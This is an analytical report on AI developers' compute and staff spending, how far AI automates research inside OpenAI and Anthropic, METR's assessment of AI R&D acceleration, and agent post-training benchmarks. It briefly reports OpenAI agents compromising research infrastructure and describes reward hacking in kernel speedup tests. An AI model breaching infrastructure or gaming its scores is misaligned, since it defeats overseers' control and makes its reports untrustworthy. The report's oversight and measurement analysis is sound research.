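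Spot prices for compute have risen by more than 40% since a low in February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. He adds that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer NVIDIA chips, which is about $11 per chip-hour and roughly twice the spot price. Newer chips perform more FLOP in an hour, so the cost per FLOP has risen less than comparing $11 with $2 suggests. Still, the $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu assume fits the period they studied better than late 2026.

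### How firm the percentages are

Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times, with values drawn at random from each range, to find out how much these uncertain inputs matter. In each run they applied one utilization for each kind of training and one price to all the models, because they judged that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. If the guess is too low for one model, it is also too low for the others, so the errors do not average out.

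MiniMax's share is high because of one video model, Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little about the model for a precise estimate of its cost, so the median of $18 million has a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu put that at about 40% of MiniMax's training compute. $18 million is more than half of the $32 million above, probably because the medians of skewed estimates don't sum to the median of the total. They find the 40% figure reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without Hailuo, the share of final runs falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. But that calculation removes Hailuo from the final runs and leaves its experiments in the total, so it understates the share for MiniMax's other models.

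Z.ai's figure has different weaknesses. It covers only fees paid to outside compute providers, and including the hardware Z.ai owns would raise its research spending and probably lower the share of final runs. The timing of the spending may matter more. Another Epoch AI page, which breaks down the spending of several AI companies, puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025. If the two figures are comparable, about 85% of Z.ai's spending came in the last six months of the year it covers, so assuming a slightly longer lag between spending and release would make the total much smaller and raise the share of final runs. The figures may not be fully comparable, since the same two sources give MiniMax $142 million for nine months and $141 million for twelve.

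All three percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Suppose a company spends 10% of its money on final runs at 25% utilization and the rest on work at 10% utilization. The final runs then perform about 22% of the FLOP, which is still a minority but about twice their share of the spending.

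### What the rest of the money buys

The remaining 77% to 90% pays for experiments at various sizes, derisking runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. No breakdown of this spending is available for the three companies. The open developers described earlier give some idea of what individual items cost, such as SmolLM3's restart, but their budgets are too small to represent OpenAI's.

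The estimates also do not divide research between pre-training and post-training. The investor documents behind the OpenAI figure list "training" and "research" separately, but Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two, so it adds them together. Even a developer would find it hard to divide its own research by stage. NVIDIA, for example, used short fine-tuning runs, which are post-training, to answer a question about mid-training, and synthetic data can serve several stages. The published totals therefore do not show whether developers now spend more on pre-training or post-training experiments.

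If most of the cost is in finding out what works, a company that learns this from its rivals should be able to spend less on experiments. Denain and Wu tested this by asking whether companies behind the frontier put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax does, at least with Hailuo included, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three uncertain data points cannot settle the question. Epoch AI's essay on companies with less compute draws a narrower conclusion from the same numbers, that imitation has not let MiniMax or Z.ai spend less on experiments than on final runs. It adds that a company that learned a rival's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model.

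### What Anthropic's filing adds

The best evidence on a frontier company is now Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 before a planned sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* extracts the compute figures. The last two rows before the percentages are the outlet's own estimates.

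| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Serving share, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Training, research and internal share, at least | 52% | 66% |

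Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI companies have been giving a growing share of their compute to customers, and guessed that OpenAI's share was near 50% or higher. Anthropic's share fell steeply over a year in which its revenue rose 14-fold. A shortage of chips may partly explain this, since Anthropic reports that customer demand exceeds its available compute. Anthropic also chooses how to divide its compute, which it runs as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it does not disclose how it decides.

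The category of training, research and internal use is broader than Epoch AI's research compute because it includes the compute Anthropic uses to run Claude for its own staff, including those who don't do research. The filing does not separate this use from training, so some of the increase since 2025 could come from employees using Claude more, rather than from more experiments or larger final runs. The figures can't confirm or refute the estimate that final runs take 10% to 20% of research spending.

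The older estimates are ageing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year and compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly seven times the total behind the 2024 estimate. OpenAI may have kept the same division between experiments and final runs as it grew, but nobody outside the company has shown that it did.

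OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, so comparable figures are not yet public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, relays OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. They list costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The payment figure doesn't show what OpenAI used the compute for.

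### Compute moves when a model is restricted

Annual totals don't show how easily a developer can switch chips between projects. Two restrictions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give a rare view of this. On 20 July, the company shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that compute for RL training fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new rules.

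The second restriction, on 7 August, applied only to Astra-class models. OpenAI confined Astra, its newest model, to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the RL workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

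Astra's initial share of the chips can be estimated from these percentages. If the 17.2% rise in the other models' allocation equals 85% of the chips Astra lost in its 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by about 2%.

In July the restriction affected a system that all the teams shared, so total RL compute fell. In August the teams had other models to work on, and most of the chips were being used for something else within a week. A rule that limits one model may therefore slow that model without slowing the company's research as a whole. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion and wants debates about the pace of AI to consider what happens to compute that new controls free up. The data come from OpenAI and cover one week of RL, so they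 don't show whether pre-training compute could be reassigned as easily. They also don't show how useful the substitute experiments were.

Long-term contracts give developers a strong reason to keep chips in use. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of use. Pausing a training run under such terms would save almost nothing unless the company used the chips for something else.

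People are harder to reassign. The news report *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* names a vice-president of research, a policy researcher and an economist among those who left.

### What people cost

Companies spend much less on staff than on compute. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives these percentages of total expenses, which include stock-based pay.

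| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

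Anthropic's filing gives firmer numbers for 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports personnel costs of $1.71 billion for the latest quarter, with about 5,300 employees. Compute cost nearly six times as much, or about $1.9 million per employee. About $1.1 billion of the personnel cost was share-based pay. Excluding that pay, compute cost about 16 times as much as staff.

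Personnel and compute costs are growing at similar rates. Personnel costs were 3.5 times as high as in the same quarter of 2025, while compute costs for the first half of 2026 were 3.8 times those of a year earlier. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. So far, the company has added people as its compute budget has grown, though many of the new staff may work in sales or support.

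Pay varies widely between developers. According to Epoch AI's essay, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Employing a researcher still costs much less than testing ideas at the scale of the Olmo team's 32-billion-parameter model. The team pre-trained that model on 512 to 1,024 chips, and $350,000 would rent about 20 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour.

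None of these figures divides people by training stage. The personnel totals cover everyone from researchers to sales staff, and OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Work such as monitoring training runs would be hard to assign to one stage anyway.

### Human data and practice environments

Contractors and firms that sell RL environments do some of the human work in post-training. A developer may record this work as a purchase rather than as staff, and the company breakdowns don't list these purchases separately.

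They do give a rough upper limit on what the two Chinese developers spent on outside data and environments. If the companies recorded this spending as neither compute nor staff, it must fall within their other expenses, which were $86 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $48 million for Z.ai over six months. The true amounts are probably well below these limits, because other expenses also include everything else the companies paid for. Even the full amounts would equal only about 60% of MiniMax's spending on research compute in the same period and about a quarter of Z.ai's.

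The ceiling is a poor guide to data spending at Anthropic or OpenAI, which have far more money to spend on specialists. The $2.9 billion that remains of Anthropic's 2025 costs after compute is too broad a category to limit data spending usefully, because Epoch AI could not separate even staff from the rest. Money is also an incomplete measure of human effort. A developer could pay the same amount for a few weeks of a surgeon's time or for months of routine labelling, and the two would be very different to automate.

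## How much of the research work AI does inside the laboratories

Company accounts show what developers spend on people and compute, but not which tasks people still do themselves. Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. Epoch AI found O*NET too coarse for AI research. For example, one task listed for computer scientists, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe most of what an AI engineer does. Epoch AI drew on earlier research and brainstorming to make its own list of over sixty tasks, grouped under six headings: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

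### One change, six kinds of work

The table breaks two projects down under the six headings. In the first, a team suspects that more science text in the mid-training mixture would make a model better at science after reinforcement learning, as the *PRISM* study found. The second project comes from a later stage. The examples are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI's list.

| Heading | A new mid-training mixture | A new kind of RL environment |
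|---|---|---|
| Decide | Is the idea worth the chips it would use? | Is this skill worth training? |
| Design | Choose the share of science text, the comparison and the test | Choose the tasks, the tools and what earns a reward |
| Build | Collect and filter the text, and remove test questions | Write the tasks, sandboxes and graders |
| Run | Train trial models and restart them when they fail | Run a short RL trial and watch for crashes |
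| Analyze | Separate a real gain from noise or leaked questions | Separate a real gain from reward hacking |
| Communicate | Report the result and recommend a mixture | Report the result and recommend adding the tasks |

The cycle then returns to Decide, because someone has to choose whether the change goes into the main run. A bad decision under one heading can spoil the work under all the others. For instance, a team that tests the change right after mid-training could miss the benefit, even if it builds and runs the experiment well.

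Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It divided tasks more finely where they involve research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth testing and which results to trust, because researchers disagree about how soon AI will acquire it. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe. The Run heading covers monitoring, keeping clusters healthy, and keeping the service for customers working.

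### A scale from no help to no human

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. The last column shows what each rating would mean for monitoring a training run.

| Level | What AI does | Monitoring a run, for example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | An engineer watches the graphs |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
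| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs and suggests causes |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | An agent traces the fault and writes a fix, and the engineer decides what to do with it |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, under supervision | An agent looks after the run and asks before restarting it |
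| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent restarts the run itself |

AL3 and AL4 differ mostly in who directs the work. At AL4 a person still corrects the agent's course and approves the result, so a high rating doesn't rule out frequent human help. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that a list of today's tasks may describe automated research badly, because AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research and may not need, for example, to write each other memos.

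### What OpenAI's figures measure

In September 2026, OpenAI published detailed figures on its researchers' use of agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or 24.8 hours, for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

Running time does not measure how much the agents accomplished. Six hours spent on a wrong approach add as much to the total as six hours spent fixing a serious fault. Individual use also varies widely around the average. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of agent output a day, while those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. A junior research scientist on $350,000 a year earns about $1,400 per working day, so an outside customer would pay about five times that much per day for agent use at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's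 own cost may be lower than its list price.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and measured each category in tokens. In January the largest was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

Token counts can understate the importance of planning. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens of code for an experiment and 500 tokens recommending that the team run it at full scale. Planning makes up about 0.25% of that output, though the recommendation could commit the team to far more compute than the code did. Still, planning's low share of tokens fits OpenAI's description of its research process, in which people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

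OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify researchers' past sessions by outcome and by how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. However, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of those successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all tasks of that length, since some failed. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may be more common in open-ended research than in routine coding.

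Some of the evidence does not rely on an AI grader. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main internal technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments report falling attendance, and one has ended its office hours. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over these questions. This is good evidence that agents have replaced some of the help researchers used to give each other, at least with infrastructure faults.

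The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Agents may not account for all of the increase, because OpenAI's compute grew over the same period.

OpenAI concludes from its measurements that it has built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The need for intervention fits that definition. OpenAI expects its overall research to speed up by less than these individual measures suggest.

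### Anthropic's automation index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research as a whole is automated. It rated 26% of the work in August at AL4, meaning Claude led the work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. It rated none of the work at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. These models may rate work by other versions of Claude too highly, and outsiders cannot check the ratings against the work. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but the trend also depends on how close the tasks were to AL4 at the start. If many were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of them to that level by August.

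The percentage of research work that AI does also depends on how the work is measured. If AI leads 16 of the 60 tasks on a list, it leads 27% of the tasks. But if those 16 tasks used to fill only a tenth of researchers' hours, it leads only 10% of the work measured by time. Weighting the tasks by importance may give another percentage.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

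Anthropic says its engineers mostly direct and review Claude, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. This suggests that engineers write less code by hand than they did in 2024, but the code figures alone don't prove it. If people wrote a fifth of the code and the total was eight times as large, each engineer would still be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024.

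To measure completed work more directly, Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

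That incident falls under Epoch AI's "Run" category, where success is easy to recognise because the jobs stop crashing. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than skilled people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. Like OpenAI, Anthropic still leaves most of the work in the "Decide" category to people.

### What staff believe about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams on how much AI helps them. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on even without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall result plausible.

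By October the estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive in informal Slack polls. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models, had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research.

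METR concluded that the survey was little help in judging the overall risk because its sample was too small and its answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to the framing of the questions, and had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers in such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. The argument based on the survey also had a gap, because AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it.

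METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field supported it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. In its updated review, METR adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the company had not published.

The February survey supported a claim that AI was not yet automating research, and the October polls suggest that AI is speeding it up dramatically. Both findings rest on self-reports, which are weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the October answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait as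 long as before for an experiment to finish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, agent spending and surveys by team. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

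The central measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreement remained. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

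*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any, to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other laboratories' models. The choice of method therefore adds at least as much uncertainty as the statistical noise in the main estimate.

Much of the acceleration also appears in models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic's pace had stayed the same apart from one jump at Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,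 in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

Anthropic's training compute has grown, but METR is sure that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* lists other possible causes, including rapid hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but they do not explain why it lasted.

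METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Staff said AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. This fits Anthropic's index, in which about three quarters of the work was below AL4 in August and none was at AL5.

METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on these than on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

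### Whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at a factor of two, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough for two years of progress to happen in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up progress considerably but had not doubled its pace. In September it again reported no sustained doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the overall effect could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one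 of the private report's leading indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

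Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. METR's factor of two is the acceleration from all causes, while Anthropic's threshold applies only to the part due to AI. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is just under the threshold, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2. The two organisations also looked at different months, so an estimate below two in August could have been right even if the pace passed two by October.

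Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret some of the redacted data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

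Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. Rapid progress may appeal to investors shortly before a share sale, but crossing the threshold would add obligations, and the company's chief executive had publicly asked the industry to slow down. METR's access is therefore valuable despite the redactions, because METR could compare Anthropic's claims with internal data. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI's figures.

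### What remains unmeasured

Two companies have now disclosed several kinds of data, but they chose different measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, proposes a common set of 14 metrics. The paper argues that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks, which concentrate on software engineering and may not reflect how much AI speeds up research in practice. There is even less data on consequences, such as whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research.

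The table compares six of these metrics with the figures described so far.

| Proposed metric | Closest published figures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Anthropic's estimates of staff productivity | Separate results for safety teams |
| Researchers' time | OpenAI's agent running time and output | How people now divide their hours |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Planning's small share of OpenAI's agent output | How often AI advice changes a major decision |
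| Reviews of how well oversight works | Anthropic's test of an AI code reviewer on past bugs | How many of AI's mistakes reach the finished product |
| Distribution of compute | OpenAI's RL allocation in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's total for training, research and internal use | How much compute goes to AI agents doing research |
| Capital's share of research spending | Anthropic's compute and staff costs for the whole company | The same costs for research alone |

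Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That figure doesn't measure how many faults in Claude's code get past both the automated reviewer and the people who approve the changes, which matters more for oversight.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each has weaknesses. If a developer let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were also finding more defects in its work, both trends together would be more alarming than either alone. Companies could start with headcount, compute and spending, which would be easy to collect. Outsiders can already estimate the first two from public sources. Recording how researchers use their time would take more effort. The team suggests that companies report commercially sensitive data to governments confidentially,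 with perhaps only industry-wide totals published.

None of the public figures break down the automation of research by training stage. OpenAI's data show that agents now do more monitoring, but not whether they mostly monitor pre-training, RL or evaluations. Anthropic's 26% could include much of the work on RL environments and almost none of the work on pre-training, or the reverse.

Anthropic has some of the underlying data. It gave METR separate figures on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and RL, and on training compute in many areas, but redacted the detailed description. Those figures measure progress and compute, so a developer would still need to record which stage each piece of human or agent work served. It could label every agent session with a stage as well as one of Epoch AI's headings, though some sessions would need more than one stage label.

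## What AI agents achieve when given a stage to carry out

Company figures on AI use describe people and agents working together, so they can't show how far an agent would get alone. Researchers test this by giving an agent one part of model training, a budget and usually a score to improve. The results depend heavily on how clear the score is and how quickly the agent can get it.

### Speeding up pre-training code

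Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

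Claude's 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the starting code was. A real training run would have less room for improvement, because engineers have already tuned the code for a large run. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, trained at about 41% of its chips' peak speed, so even perfect code could do the same arithmetic only about 2.4 times as fast on those chips. Anthropic advises using the test only to compare models with each other and with a person on the same task.

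In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a project in which an agent tries to improve the pre-training of a small language model. The agent can edit only the file with the training code. According to techntrek (2026), it cannot change the data loading or the evaluation, and its only goal is to lower the loss on unseen text, measured in bits per byte. Results in this measure stay roughly comparable even if the agent changes the model's vocabulary. Each trial lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about 100 overnight.

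Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent work for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When he applied them to a larger but still small model, training became 11% faster. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes another session, in which an agent improved the score by 2.82% in 10.5 hours on one H100. The agent noticed that one part of the network had no regularisation, a common guard against overfitting, although skilled researchers had maintained the code for months. Neither account compares the agent with people given the same time.

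The largest gain in that session came from halving the batch size. This may partly reflect the five-minute limit, since smaller batches allow more updates before time runs out. The agent also tunes the code for one chip, so adlrocha warns that the results don't transfer to other machines.

Google's AlphaEvolve was an earlier case, from 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search builds on the better ones. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, credit this approach with genuine algorithmic discoveries. They also cite a 2025 benchmark on speeding up the pre-training of a GPT-2-sized model, in which the best agents achieved only 46% of the speed-up people had found, even with hints. A year later, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline on a similar task, according to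 Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

A faster component does not always make training faster. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the team times each new kernel, a small program that carries out a network's arithmetic on a chip, alone and then inside a real training loop. The team counts a kernel as reward hacking if it appears more than 2% faster alone but crashes during training or keeps less than half of its speed-up there.

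### Finding and writing training data

It is harder to give an agent quick feedback on its choice of mid-training data, because some benefits, like those of science text in the *PRISM* study, appear only after reinforcement learning.

Some systems do give agents data work, but for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two, DataMaster and ANDES. DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative ways to prepare the data, a shared pool of datasets it has found and a record of lessons from earlier attempts. ANDES writes synthetic data and uses diagnostic reports on the results to decide what to write next.

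In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked a Claude Sonnet 5 agent to improve the behaviour of a near-production model, an early checkpoint of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. The researchers scored the agent using Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations to look for problems such as deception.

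In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The agent's work accounts for only part of the 65%, because the checkpoint had already received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data. The agent also chose its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The team did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using such data in the middle of a training sequence.

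### Post-training a small model

PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can handle post-training from start to finish. Rank and colleagues give the agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code or training data. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Each agent faces 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks. For a human baseline, the paper uses the version of each model that its developer post-trained.

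In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write Python functions. The agent found public training data and wrote a filter to remove test questions. Its first attempt, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It then fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the new model from loading, and used the remaining time for another round of training on 30,000 examples. The score rose from zero to 37.3%, and the agent's own model use cost $4.62.

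The table shows the best agent in the original paper alongside a later result from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The later result covers only one base model, Qwen3-4B, so the two pairs of columns are not directly comparable.

| Test | Opus 4.6, four models | Official versions | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3-4B | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5.0 | 29.2 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| School mathematics | 41.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
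| Graduate-level science | 25.5 | 36.2 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Programming | 24.7 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Function calling | 75.9 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Creative writing | 7.8 | 70.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Health advice | 18.8 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Weighted average | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

Much of the gain in the original paper may have come from teaching models to answer in the right format. Without further training, the base models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. That increase is about two thirds of the improvement Opus 4.6 achieved. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching format and instruction following, but thought matching the official versions would probably take distillation or reinforcement learning.

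GPT-5.6 Sol's result exceeds that mark. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 4.5%, so the agent closed about 79% of the gap to the official version. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the corresponding gap across four models. The change in base models explains some of the difference, but the later agents are clearly better at this work.

Agents do best on function calling, where a model has to produce a correctly formatted request to a tool. In the original paper, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 to 89% on this test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. This result was unusually good, as the same agent averaged 30.8% on function calling across all base models and runs. The agent could also sacrifice the model's other abilities to raise this one score, whereas Google needed a model that could do many other things.

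The benchmark provides little evidence about whether agents can manage reinforcement learning, because every agent in the original paper relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried the reinforcement learning method GRPO, always after fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3% of its tasks. Many agents also stopped well before the ten-hour limit.

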